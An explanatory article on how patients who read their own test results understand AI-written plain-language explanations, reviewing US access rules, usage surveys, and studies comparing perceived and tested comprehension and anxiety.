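# How laypeople interpret AI explanations of their own test results

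## Why are people reading their test results with an AI?

The report of a blood test or scan is terse, technical and written for the doctor who ordered the test. Until a few years ago, most patients learned what was in it from that doctor. Many now open it themselves, on a phone, before any clinician has spoken to them, and some give it to an AI to put into everyday words. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then explains the result in a short summary or a chat. An AI explanation can be accurate and still leave its reader with the wrong idea, so besides studying the text, researchers look at what people understood, how worried they are, what they now believe about their health and whether they call a doctor.

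### How the report reached the patient first

Americans have long had a legal right to see their health records, but patients often could not see laboratory and imaging results until a clinician had reviewed them (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, 2026). The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, prohibited "information blocking", or practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. The rules implementing the ban applied from April 5, 2021. Many health organisations responded by sending results to the patient portal, the website or app where patients see their records, as soon as they were ready.

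Under the official guidance, the Act requires a little less than the immediate release that news stories usually describe. *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021) states that providers have no duty to publish results unasked, but must respond promptly once a patient requests them. A companion answer, *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021), brings the requirement close to immediate release. A blanket policy of holding back laboratory results "for any period of time" so that a clinician can look first would probably count as interference, and the exception for preventing harm does not cover it. Providers also cannot safely keep a result from a patient who has already logged in to look for it. The simplest way for a hospital with a portal to comply is to release every result immediately.

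The results released to patients include written imaging and pathology findings as well as laboratory reports, according to OpenNotes' *Patients and investigators determining optimal methods for releasing test results*, so a patient can learn of a cancer from a portal. TechTarget reported that AMGA, a trade group for medical practices, objected in October 2025 to the regulators' view that a delay of even a few hours counts as interference. Some states have since legislated short delays for sensitive results. The Conversation's *The 21st Century Cures Act requires that patients receive medical results immediately* reports that patients overwhelmingly preferred immediate release, even those with abnormal results, though looking made some of them worry more.

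Access is patchier elsewhere. In England, patients can see results from their GP record in the NHS App, generally once the practice has filed them. The EU's 2025 regulation on a European Health Data Space provides for immediate electronic access, but this will not cover laboratory results and images until 2031.

### How many read first, and how well they think they understand

In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026, Jemar Bather of New York University and colleagues analyzed the 2024 Health Information National Trends Survey, a US government survey of adults. According to MDLinx's *Most patients view their test results before their doctor* (2026), the analysis covered 4,982 respondents who had access to their electronic records and had received a test result in the past year, representing nearly 175 million adults. Of these, 68.6% had viewed results before hearing from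 a provider.

That percentage depends on which patients are counted. Richwine and colleagues used the same survey and found 57.6% among all 6,045 patients with a recent test, and 76% among those who had used a portal in the past year. All three figures are correct. Bather's counts only tested patients who had online access, whether or not they used it. Only about 27% of the households that received the survey returned a complete questionnaire. The analysts weighted the answers to correct for that, but people who ignore government questionnaires may well ignore portal messages too.

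Bather and colleagues also reported how well the early viewers thought they had understood what their results showed and meant for their care. In the full split given by HealthDay (2026), 34.9% answered "very well", 31.7% "well", 26.8% "fairly well" and 6.6% "poorly". The share who failed to understand is either a third or one in fifteen, depending on how "fairly well" is counted. Richwine and colleagues counted it as not understanding, which gave them 66% who understood. They compared this with the 89% who found information in their portal easy to understand in general, but that figure includes people who answered "somewhat easy", so some of the gap comes from its more generous cutoff.

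The difference between groups of readers is harder to explain away. Among patients with high digital literacy (ease with technology and with finding health information online), 77% said they understood, compared with 53% of those with low digital literacy. These figures measure only perceived understanding, because the survey didn't test whether the people who answered "very well" were right.

The fieldwork ran from March to September 2024, before most of the AI products described below existed. The survey therefore measures the gap that AI explanations are supposed to fill, but doesn't show whether they fill it. José Pagán, one of Bather's co-authors, has suggested filling it with plain-language AI summaries and an easy way to ask follow-up questions.

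### What a reader has to make sense of

Here is an invented example. A healthy woman of 44 has a routine blood test, and her portal shows five lines.

| Test | Her result | Reference range | Flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haemoglobin | 13.4 g/dL | 12.0–15.5 | |
| White blood cells | 5.8 × 10⁹/L | 4.0–11.0 | |
| Sodium | 139 mmol/L | 135–145 | |
| Creatinine | 0.8 mg/dL | 0.5–1.1 | |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 41 U/L | 7–35 | HIGH |

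The reader's eye goes to the last line. For most tests, the reference range is the interval that holds the middle 95% of values measured in a healthy group, not a border between health and illness. One healthy person in twenty therefore falls outside the range on any single test. If tests were independent, the chance that a healthy person has at least one value out of range would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n tests, which is about 23% for the five lines above and 64% for a panel of twenty. Real tests overlap, so the true figures are somewhat lower, but it is still common for a long panel to have at least one flag. Diana Wilkins, an expert quoted in University at Buffalo's *Should you read your lab results before your doctor does?* (2026), says that values can look abnormal and still be acceptable, and that patients worry over them needlessly.

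People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that a value inside the reference range rules out disease. A change within the range can also matter to a doctor who knows the earlier values.

Now suppose the same woman has a CT scan for a suspected kidney stone, and the radiologist adds a sentence: "Incidental 4 mm solid nodule at the right lung base; no routine follow-up in a low-risk patient." An incidental finding is something a test shows that it was not done to find. Small lung nodules are common and mostly harmless, often old scars. The sentence is meant to reassure, but it will only reassure a reader who knows this. The reassurance also depends on her being "low-risk," which depends largely on whether she has smoked. An AI given only this sentence can translate every word correctly without being able to tell her whether the reassurance applies to her.

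A false positive is a result that points to a disease the person does not have. If further tests show a healthy liver, the high ALT was a false positive as a sign of liver disease, even though the laboratory measured it correctly. The rarer the disease, the larger the share of positive results that are false, which most people find surprising. For example, a test might detect 90 of every 100 people with a disease and wrongly flag 5 of every 100 without it. Among 1,000 people, 10 of whom are ill, it would flag 9 of the ill and about 50 of the healthy, so only about 15% of those who test positive would have the disease.

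### Three routes to an explanation

The woman in the example could get her AI explanation in three ways, which differ in who has checked it and how much information the model has.

A patient's doctor might send her an AI explanation. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, clinicians use Art, a tool made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. As a clinician reviews new results, Art drafts a plain-language note to the patient, which the clinician can edit before sending. That makes it a reviewed explanation, and Stanford has a tool that works on the same principle. Clinicians have their own reasons to want such a tool. General practitioners interviewed in *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation* noticed that patients who read results online often get in touch again to ask what they mean. The weakness of this approach is that, under immediate release,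 the original report can be on the patient's phone well before the clinician gets to it.

The laboratory's app or the portal might offer an explanation that no clinician has checked. On March 2, 2026, Quest Diagnostics (2026), one of the largest US laboratory companies, launched AI Companion, a chat feature in its patient app built on Google's Gemini models. It uses up to five years of the patient's Quest results to define terms, say whether a value is high or low, point out trends and suggest questions for the doctor. Quest describes it as for "educational purposes only". Labcorp (2026), a rival, followed in May with an app that runs partly on OpenAI's models. Epic has added a chatbot to its MyChart portal, and TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* describes it as answering health questions. A portal assistant can draw on much more of the patient's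 record than a laboratory's can. An executive at Reid Health, an early customer, told Epic that its assistant uses the patient's wider history, including twelve months of test results. Quest's tool works from Quest's laboratory data, so it would have no record of the lung nodule unless the patient mentioned it.

Or she might copy the text or photograph the page and give it to a general chatbot. On January 7, 2026, OpenAI introduced a dedicated health space, described in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), where users could connect medical records. It opened to a small group and excluded the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. On July 23, OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that it was opening the service to US adults, including those with free accounts. It also no longer required users to go to the separate space, because more than 70% of early users' health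 conversations were happening outside it. In November, Pennic (2026) reported in *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic's Claude* that paying Claude users could link records held by athenahealth, another records company.

These connections blur what used to be the clearest difference between a chatbot and a portal, which was access to the patient's record. A chatbot given only a pasted ALT value has no information about the patient's medicines or last year's result, but one linked to the record may have both. The remaining difference is whether a clinician has checked the explanation. Evidence about checked explanations does not automatically apply to unchecked ones, or vice versa.

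### How many people do this

The best current estimate is that about one in five American adults uses AI to help understand test results. It comes from two 2026 national surveys that asked about this use specifically. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June, and 20% said they ever use chatbots to help understand laboratory results. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 19% had used AI in the past year to explain medical tests, laboratory results or diagnoses, a slightly broader category. In the same poll, 13% said they had entered personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an AI tool.

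Larger numbers are in circulation, and most of them count something else:

- OpenAI's figure of more than 300 million people a week, up from 230 million in January, covers every kind of health question put to ChatGPT worldwide, recipes for a healthier diet included.
- A second poll by KFF (2026), from June, found 29% of US adults using AI at least monthly for health information of any kind, up from 17% two years earlier.
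- The 44% in a survey by West Health and Gallup is a share of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, and the task was interpreting "medical information", which need not be a test result.
- Labcorp's 41% does concern laboratory results, but the company published it in a product announcement with no sample size or method. It is double what Pew and KFF found, and deserves much less weight.

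KFF asked adults who had used AI for health in the past year why they did so. Speed was the most common major reason, cited by 65%. For 28%, a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Since these users make up 32% of adults, that is about 9% of all adults. Immediate release of results is therefore part of the explanation, but only for a minority of users. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and lack of a regular provider or an appointment for 18%, so some of these readers have no clinician's call to wait for.

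The people who see their results first also differ somewhat from those who ask a chatbot. Bather and colleagues found early viewing more common among older patients and those with several chronic conditions. But Pew found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Findings from a study that recruits keen young chatbot users may not apply to a 70-year-old with kidney disease who opens her portal every month.

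### How researchers measure what readers take away

The easiest way to study an AI explanation is a vignette study, in which volunteers read the explanation and imagine that the result is theirs. Vignette studies are quick, every participant can see the same result, such as an ALT of 41, and a bad explanation harms nobody. But the volunteers have nothing at stake. A volunteer who says she would wait two weeks before calling a doctor doesn't actually have to wait. Studies of patients reading their own results avoid this problem, but each patient has a different result, and the researchers have less control over what else the patients read or hear.

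In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to get either the original report alone or the report with an AI explanation. With enough people, the two groups start out alike in education, anxiety and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the explanation. Many vignette studies also randomise their volunteers, which gives solid evidence of cause and effect in an imagined situation.

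Researchers must also choose what to measure. To measure perceived understanding, they ask readers to rate, often from 1 to 5, how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand this result". Similar scales measure worry and trust. To measure tested understanding, they use a comprehension quiz, with questions such as which of the five values is out of range or whether the nodule needs another scan. Quizzes are better evidence, but only about what they cover. A reader could get full marks on a quiz made up of definitions, such as those of "nodule" and "reference range", and still wrongly believe that she has lung cancer.

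Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect size, most commonly Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average with the explanation − average without it) / standard deviation

If readers with an AI explanation average 7 out of 10 on a quiz, readers without one average 6, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average reader with an explanation scores higher than about 69% of readers without one.

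Higher quiz scores are better, but whether less worry is better depends on the test result. A fall in worry of half a standard deviation would be welcome in the woman with an ALT of 41, but dangerous in someone whose potassium is high enough to stop the heart.

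## Do people understand their results better, or only feel that they do?

People who read an AI explanation feel that they understand the result much better. In the few studies where researchers tested their understanding, the improvement tends to be smaller. Most of the evidence concerns scans and biopsies, because those reports are written in prose that a language model can rewrite. There is much less evidence on blood tests.

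### How readers rate AI explanations

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies in which 387 lay people and 121 clinicians judged radiology reports that an AI model had put into plain language. On a scale from 1 to 5, lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 on average and of the AI versions at 4.04. Some studies collected ratings only for the AI version, so the fairer comparison comes from the ten studies in which the same people rated both. In those, the AI version scored 2.00 points higher out of a possible 4, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.54 to 2.46.

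The review also describes the gain as an 87% improvement, which it gets by dividing 4.04 by 2.16. This percentage is best ignored because it depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1.16 and 3.04, and the improvement would be 162%.

Clinicians rated the AI versions 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. They gave lower ratings for suitability for release to patients (3.93) and for agreement that the text had no potential for harm (3.79). About 7.2% of AI versions contained an error, and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one that could change the diagnosis or how serious it appears. The 0.9% figure comes from only two studies, which found 38 such errors in 4,037 reports. Newer models probably do better. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and clinicians rated GPT-4 well above GPT-3.5 for accuracy (4.77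 against 4.09).

The review is weaker evidence on understanding than its size suggests. The median study had 17 lay readers, and only two of the 38 studies randomly assigned patients to receive either an AI version or a standard report. In the others, people often rated both texts, and a plain summary is bound to seem clear next to a page of jargon. Results also varied a great deal between studies, so the average of 2.00 is less precise than its interval implies. Above all, the ratings measure perceived understanding, which Alabed and colleagues warn may not match what people actually understand. They ask future researchers to test comprehension. None of the studies looked at patients putting their own reports into a chatbot, although many people now get explanations this way.

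Readers might rate AI explanations highly simply because AI is new. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, Anand, Ghersin and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by hiding which text was which. At St Mark's, a London bowel hospital, 61 patients with an anal fistula (an abnormal tunnel between the bowel and the skin) read an original MRI report, not their own, and a GPT-4o summary of it, in random order. They rated the summary easier to understand, by 1.19 points for a simple case and 1.60 points for a complex one. The preference seems to be mostly about the writing, although patients correctly identified the AI text 74% of the time for the simple case and 62% for the complex one.

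In the same study, doctors checked 250 of the summaries and found hallucinations (statements with no basis in the original) in 29 of them. Typically the model gave the wrong clock-face position for the fistula. A reader's rating would not reveal this error, because a sentence that puts the fistula at three o'clock is as easy to read as one that puts it at nine. The doctors judged that 2.4% of cases could cause mild harm and none anything worse.

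Readability formulas have a similar blind spot. Researchers use them a lot because, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains, asking human readers is slow and expensive. The most common is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

In the pooled studies, the average reading level of CT reports dropped from grade 13.4 (university) to grade 7.3 (early secondary school). But the readability formula doesn't account for meaning. It puts "The lump is benign" at grade 0.7 and "The lump is not benign" at grade 0.5, although they mean opposite things.

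### Patients reading their own scans

Ratings are more convincing when they come from patients reading about their own disease. Philipp Prucker and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich collected such ratings in *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025). In April and May 2025, they enrolled 200 adults with cancer, average age 64, who were having a routine CT scan to check the state of their disease. Half received the standard report, and the other half received a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that hospitals can run on their own computers. A radiologist had to review each simplified report.

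Patients needed a median of two minutes to read the simplified report and seven to read the standard one. They also found the simplified report less mentally taxing and more useful. The odds ratio for self-rated comprehension was 13.28 (95% confidence interval 9.31 to 18.93), which is a very large difference but does not mean that patients understood thirteen times as much. If half the patients with standard reports rated their comprehension above some point on the scale, this ratio would put 93% of patients with simplified reports above the same point.

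*LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* (Yee) again measures comprehension by the patients' own opinion, given on seven-point scales. Ratings improved most for readability (odds ratio 42.2) and clarity (20.6), the questions closest to the wording of the text, less for comprehension, and least for usefulness (5.5). Odds ratios from different questions aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect this pattern if patients were mainly reacting to how easy the report was to read. Reading time doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a text can be quick to read because it is clear or because it leaves things out.

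The trial's design also has two weaknesses. Staff alternated patients between the two kinds of report, so anyone who knew the last assignment could predict the next and might have steered a patient toward one kind. And the patients knew which kind they had. Neither weakness seems likely to explain an effect this large, but both could have inflated it.

When radiologists checked the simplified reports, they found factual errors in 6%, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in another 3%. Severe factual errors and severe omissions each affected 4% of reports. Those two rates are well above the pooled 0.9% for significant errors, but with 100 patients in the group, each represents only about four reports, and the studies may have defined serious errors differently. The figures also don't show how often patients came away misinformed. The researchers nevertheless advised patients not to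 simplify reports with ChatGPT unless a doctor is involved (*AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports*, The ASCO Post, 2025).

One of the two randomised trials in the pooled review is now mainly of historical interest. *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension* (Berigan, Short and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 99 patients in Vermont, who all received their standard report in the portal. Some got only that report, while others also got a summary by Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard), an interactive plain-language version from the commercial product Scanslated, or both. According to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*, patients reported better understanding with Scanslated (odds ratio 3.09) and with the combination (5.02). The article lists no such gain for the Gemini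 summary alone, but with about 25 patients per group, the trial could easily have missed one. The trial also has a conflict of interest, because its co-author Nicholas Befera founded and runs Scanslated, according to Duke Pathology's *New Patient-Friendly Pathology Reports Transform Patients’ Access to Information*.

The most durable finding from Vermont is that staff had to change 41 of the 51 Gemini summaries before releasing them, usually to remove suggestions about prognosis, treatment or cause. Gemini had generated these from the patient's report alone.

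At Emory University in Atlanta, Hanzhou Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to build a web app with a summary of the patient's report, clickable definitions and short videos. They enrolled 100 patients in the summer of 2025. RT Medical, an imaging-software company, describes the study on its blog. Radiologists cut an average of 24.75 words from each summary and added 0.13. Patients' median rating of their own comprehension rose from 4 to 5 out of 5 after they used the app.

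That result is weak evidence. The study seems to have had no control group, and 5 is the top of the scale. Patients also joined before their scans, so their first rating may have been about radiology reports in general and their second about the report the app had just explained.

These patients rated their understanding at 4 before they had seen the app, while lay readers in the pooled studies gave original reports 2.16. In the US government survey described earlier, two-thirds of patients who read their results first said they had understood them "well" or "very well", mostly without any AI. Unlike a volunteer reading a stranger's report, a patient knows why her doctor ordered the scan and perhaps what the last one found. Patients may be overrating themselves, and the survey also covered simpler tests, but the two-point gain in the pooled studies probably exaggerates how much an AI explanation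 adds to an ordinary patient's sense of understanding her own result.

The AI explanations in Munich, Vermont and Atlanta were all reviewed, so these ratings are weak evidence about what a chatbot writes for someone at home.

### What a quiz finds

The best demonstration that plain wording can change what people know involved no AI. Cathryn Lapedis of the University of Michigan and colleagues recruited 2,238 adults aged 55 to 84 who had a prostate and had never had prostate cancer. It was a vignette study. Participants imagined that they had gone to the doctor with urinary symptoms, had a biopsy and were now opening the result in a portal. Each saw one of three reports: the format used at the university's hospital, the format used at a Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital, or a plain-language report that the researchers had designed. HealthDay's *Patient-Centered Pathology Reports Improve Prostate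 Cancer Understanding* (2025) gives the share who answered each question correctly:

| Question | Plain report | University format | VA format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the report show prostate cancer? | 93% | 39% | 56% |
| Is the risk low or high? | 93% | 41% | 36% |
| What is the Gleason score (how aggressive the cancer is)? | 84% | 48% | 40% |

Most people who read the university's standard report did not realise that it described cancer. This may be largely because it uses the term "prostatic adenocarcinoma" where the plain report uses "prostate cancer". Someone who doesn't recognise the first term is unlikely to answer the later questions correctly.

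Lapedis and colleagues also asked about worry. Compared with readers of the standard formats, readers of the plain report worried more when the cancer was high-risk and less when it was low-risk. The plain report brought their worry closer to the actual risk, which is a better outcome than less worry on average. This finding is easy to misreport. The headline of the University of Michigan's *People find medical test results hard to understand, increasing overall worry*, for example, suggests that jargon makes everyone more anxious.

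The human-designed report sets a demanding standard, and the study that comes closest to testing whether an AI could meet it collected only ratings. In *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, 41 men with prostate cancer each read a biopsy report written by ChatGPT that was not about them, and 76% strongly agreed that it was well structured and easy to follow. Nobody asked them what the biopsy had found. A rating of 4 out of 5 would not show that an AI explanation meets that standard.

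Researchers who quizzed people on AI explanations have found gains in understanding. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), 800 patients took part in a clinical evaluation of simplified radiology reports, and both their own ratings and their objective comprehension improved significantly. This is probably the best evidence so far that the improvement isn't purely a feeling. But "significantly" means only that the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and with hundreds of people even a tiny gain can be significant. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 803 online volunteers, correct answers rose significantly from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7, an effect size of about 0.12.

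The gap between that result and the prostate study's is very large, and most of it probably has nothing to do with who wrote the plain version. The volunteers who read the original brain scan report, more than four in five of whom had a university degree, already got 80% of the questions right, so there was little room to improve. In the prostate study, most people who read the standard reports couldn't answer the first question. A plain version raises quiz scores a lot when something important is hard to understand in the original and the questions ask about it.

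Some studies quiz participants but still can't show that the AI explanations helped. Lamb (2026), in *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, reports that 54 people answered 98.1% of questions correctly after using the app Patiently AI. But they had the original notes as well as the AI version, and the paper reports no score for people who had only the originals. If the questions were easy, people with only the originals might also have scored 98%.

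Testing patients on their own results is harder because every patient needs a different answer key, but it can be done. In *Patient‐centred pathology reporting improves patient experience and understanding of disease*, Al Saffar, Thomson and colleagues (2024) tested men who had just had their prostates removed on what their own pathology reports contained, within 72 hours and again at four weeks. Men given a plain-language report, also written by humans, understood more than those without one. The same design would work well for testing AI explanations.

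### Confident and wrong

The clearest sign that people's confidence can differ from their understanding comes from a very small study. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (Sunshine, Honce and colleagues, 2025), four volunteers from a Colorado health system's patient council read 30 anonymous reports on scans of the brain, neck and spine. After each report, they read a summary of it that GPT-4 had written in October 2023. They rated their confidence and wrote down what they thought the radiologist's main point was, once after the report and again after the summary. The researchers then compared these answers with the radiologists' own.

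| | After the original report | After the AI summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident of understanding | 26% | 98% |
| Main point matched the radiologist's | 60% | 74% |

Confidence rose by 72 percentage points and accuracy by 14. The summary moved 23% of answers closer to the radiologist's and 6% further away.

After the volunteers read the summaries, only two of their 118 confidence ratings fell short of confident, but about 31 of their answers missed the main point. Even if both unconfident responses were among those misses, about 29 answers, or roughly a quarter of the total, were confident and wrong. After the original reports, only 26% of responses were confident, so nearly all of those would have had to be wrong for confident mistakes to be as common. The summaries therefore reduced the number of mistakes overall but almost certainly increased the number that readers made confidently.

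The exact percentages deserve little confidence. The 118 responses come from four people, all 55 or older and willing to sit on a hospital committee, and the analysis treats each response as if it came from a different person. The volunteers always read the summary second, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt at the same case. A patient might also reasonably choose a different main point from the radiologist's.

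Some of the mistakes may have come from the summaries themselves. The four radiologists who checked them saw no invented findings, but in 18% of their assessments they judged that a summary underplayed something significant, and in 12% that it overstated something minor. One summary called a vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your neck". Another described a brain volume at the 6th percentile, smaller than in about 94 of 100 comparable people, as "a bit below average". Neither phrase is exactly false, but a reader could understand it fully and still not learn that the finding might matter.

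### How one text earns two scores

A rating and a quiz can give different results for the same text. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman from the earlier example, who has a 4 mm lung nodule: "The scan also showed a tiny spot, 4 mm across, at the bottom of your right lung. Spots like this are common and usually harmless. People at low risk do not need another scan." Suppose also that she smoked for twenty years and doesn't know that this affects her risk. Here is how she might answer.

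| Question | Her answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well do you understand this result, from 1 to 5? | 5 | Top rating |
| How big is the spot? | 4 mm | Correct |
| Where is it? | In the right lung | Correct |
| Do people at low risk need another scan? | No | Correct |
| Might you need another scan? | No | Wrong |

Her rating is sincere. The sentences were easy, and she saw no sign that she was missing information. People judge their understanding partly by how easily they can read a text, and they have few reasons to stop when it contains no hard words. With the original report, she would have got stuck on "nodule" and "low-risk patient", felt unsure and perhaps asked someone. An AI explanation makes the text easier to read whether or not it supplies the missing information.

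If the quiz had only the first three factual questions, she would score 100%. Only the last question requires her to apply the text to herself, and it's the one that matters for what she does next.

Even experts disagree about which questions belong in such a quiz. *ReLay* (2026), a study of AI summaries of medical research, had GPT-4o draft ten questions per article and asked three medical annotators to choose the four that mattered most to a lay reader. On a shared set of articles, the questions that two annotators both picked made up 41% of those that either picked. Much of that disagreement is legitimate, since several questions may be equally good, but it means that two careful teams could test the same explanation and report different scores.

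Ratings also depend on the question asked. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, 100 volunteers with no medical training read shoulder MRI reports that ChatGPT had simplified. Only 47% agreed that they understood the terms and 58% that they could identify the important findings, but 72% agreed with a statement about feeling informed by a doctor. Some volunteers evidently felt informed without feeling that they understood the terms, so a researcher who had asked only the last question would have reported a much better result.

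A more useful approach is to ask for the rating and then test whether it is accurate. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), 15 participants rated how confident they were about using a diabetes-risk tool, then had to describe exactly how they would use it. Pairing each person's two answers would let researchers directly count how many people were confident but wrong, instead of working it out from totals as in the Colorado study.

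### Age, education and language

In *Enhancing patient engagement and understanding*, Lustria, Aliche and colleagues found that older adults identified abnormal laboratory results more accurately than younger adults. They surveyed 276 US adults with at least one chronic condition, asking them to pick out the values outside the reference range in common laboratory results. The survey did not involve AI. Participants aged 65 and over averaged 18.56 out of 21, compared with 16.95 for those aged 18 to 34. Age still predicted the score after the researchers accounted for chronic conditions and portal use.

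The researchers add that older people did better on the test but more often reported difficulty, which would make them underconfident. The evidence that they more often reported difficulty is weak. Among people aged 65 and over, 25.9% said they didn't know how to interpret laboratory values, compared with 17.9% of the youngest group, but the differences between age groups were not statistically significant. On a similar question, 10.9% of the oldest group said they didn't understand which values are normal or abnormal, compared with 20.5% of the youngest. Lustria and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which younger people rated their own understanding lower.

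The test scores may also reflect how participants were recruited. Most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and received about $2 each. To find enough older people, the researchers also wrote to a university's registry of research volunteers over 60, of whom about 3% responded. Those who responded were probably more interested in health, and more patient with a 19-question test, than people hurrying through paid surveys. Age, portal use and number of conditions together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, so age is a poor guide to what a patient will understand.

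The study with 800 patients is consistent with this, since older readers understood simplified reports better than younger ones with the same level of education. Matching on education matters wherever older people have had less schooling, because a simple comparison by age would mix the effects of age and education. Experience is a plausible explanation, since someone who has had a cholesterol test every year for two decades has had practice reading the results. But people who read results well don't necessarily gain a lot from an AI explanation. In the Munich trial, patients with an average age of 64 welcomed one, though it remains unknown whether it corrects more of their mistakes than it would for a 30-year-old.

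There is some evidence that AI explanations give the most help to people who have the most trouble understanding their results. The Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* describes a lung-screening survey in which the benefits were greatest among people who reported weaker English and lower health literacy. This suggests that trials with well-educated online volunteers understate how much AI explanations could help other people. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, however, readers with a degree gave reports slightly higher readability scores than readers without one (3.70 against 3.33). With only 21 readers, the difference could easily be chance.

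The AI versions may also still be too hard to read. Alabed and colleagues put the reading age of these versions at about 11 to 13, which is much easier than university level but still above the UK average of about nine. The volunteers in these studies tended to be younger and better educated than patients in general, so an explanation that suits them could be too hard for a large part of the public. Only two of the 38 studies recorded ethnicity.

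Language has received even less attention. In 29 of the 38 studies, the AI wrote in English, and most of the others used Turkish or a European language. For a patient who doesn't read the language of the original report, an AI explanation could provide the only information she can understand, and her rating of the original would be of little use. She is also least able to check the explanation against the original. One study produced versions in English, Spanish, Korean, Chinese and Swahili, with a total of 26 lay readers across the five languages.

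## Do AI explanations calm people or frighten them?

On average, AI explanations don't seem to frighten people. It's less clear whether they calm people, because worry stayed the same in a large randomised trial and fell mainly in studies with no clear control group.

### How much people worry without AI

The best baseline is a survey from May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports responses from 8,139 people who had used the patient portals of four US academic medical centres. Almost all (95.7%) wanted to keep getting results immediately, even if no clinician had looked at them yet. Among people whose latest result was not normal, 95.3% wanted the same.

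Steitz and colleagues found that 45.9% of people felt less worried after viewing their results and 7.5% felt more worried. CT Lin, a co-author, describes the second group in UCHealth's *Can AI translations of medical test results reduce confusion and anxiety* (2025) as the 8% whom doctors don't yet help enough. The 7.5% figure combines people with normal and abnormal results. Worry rose in 16.5% of people with abnormal results, compared with 5.0% of people with normal results. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and type of test, abnormal results were associated with 2.71 times the odds of greater worry (99% confidence interval 1.96 to 3.74).

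The 5.0% figure is uncertain because the paper gives it as a share of 5,918 people with normal results, but only 3,582 respondents said their result was normal. The "not normal" group also includes people who didn't know what their result was. Only 18.8% of the people who received the survey responded, so respondents may have been unusually keen on portals.

Waiting is stressful too. In *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, a study of a low-income community, many people said that waiting for a clinician to contact them made them more anxious than getting the result, even a bad one. But not everyone wants results immediately. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, describes a study in which most Dutch portal users chose a one-day delay for laboratory results, although some later shortened it.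 It also cites research in which people caring for children with cancer preferred to hear abnormal results from the child's doctor.

### A trial in which worry did not change

Alarifi and colleagues measured anxiety as well as understanding in their trial of a brain scan report. They paid 803 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $0.25 each to read about the same scan, an MRI of a man's brain and the veins that drain it. Half read the original report, and the other half read a version that ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking wrote when asked "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" Everyone then took a seven-question quiz and answered three questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5, about health worry, unease and dwelling on pain.

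| | Original report | AI version | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz score, out of 7 | 5.61 | 5.78 | 0.12 |
| Anxiety, from 1 to 5 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.01 |

The effect size for the quiz follows from the difference between the averages, 0.17, and the standard deviations of the two groups, 1.49 and 1.31:

combined standard deviation = √((1.49² + 1.31²) / 2) ≈ 1.40

d = 0.17 / 1.40 ≈ 0.12

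This is one extra correct answer for every six readers, and even that gain is a little uncertain. The researchers' p-value of 0.007 comes from a test that compares the rank order of scores, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference in averages, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.02 to 0.36 questions, which just includes zero.

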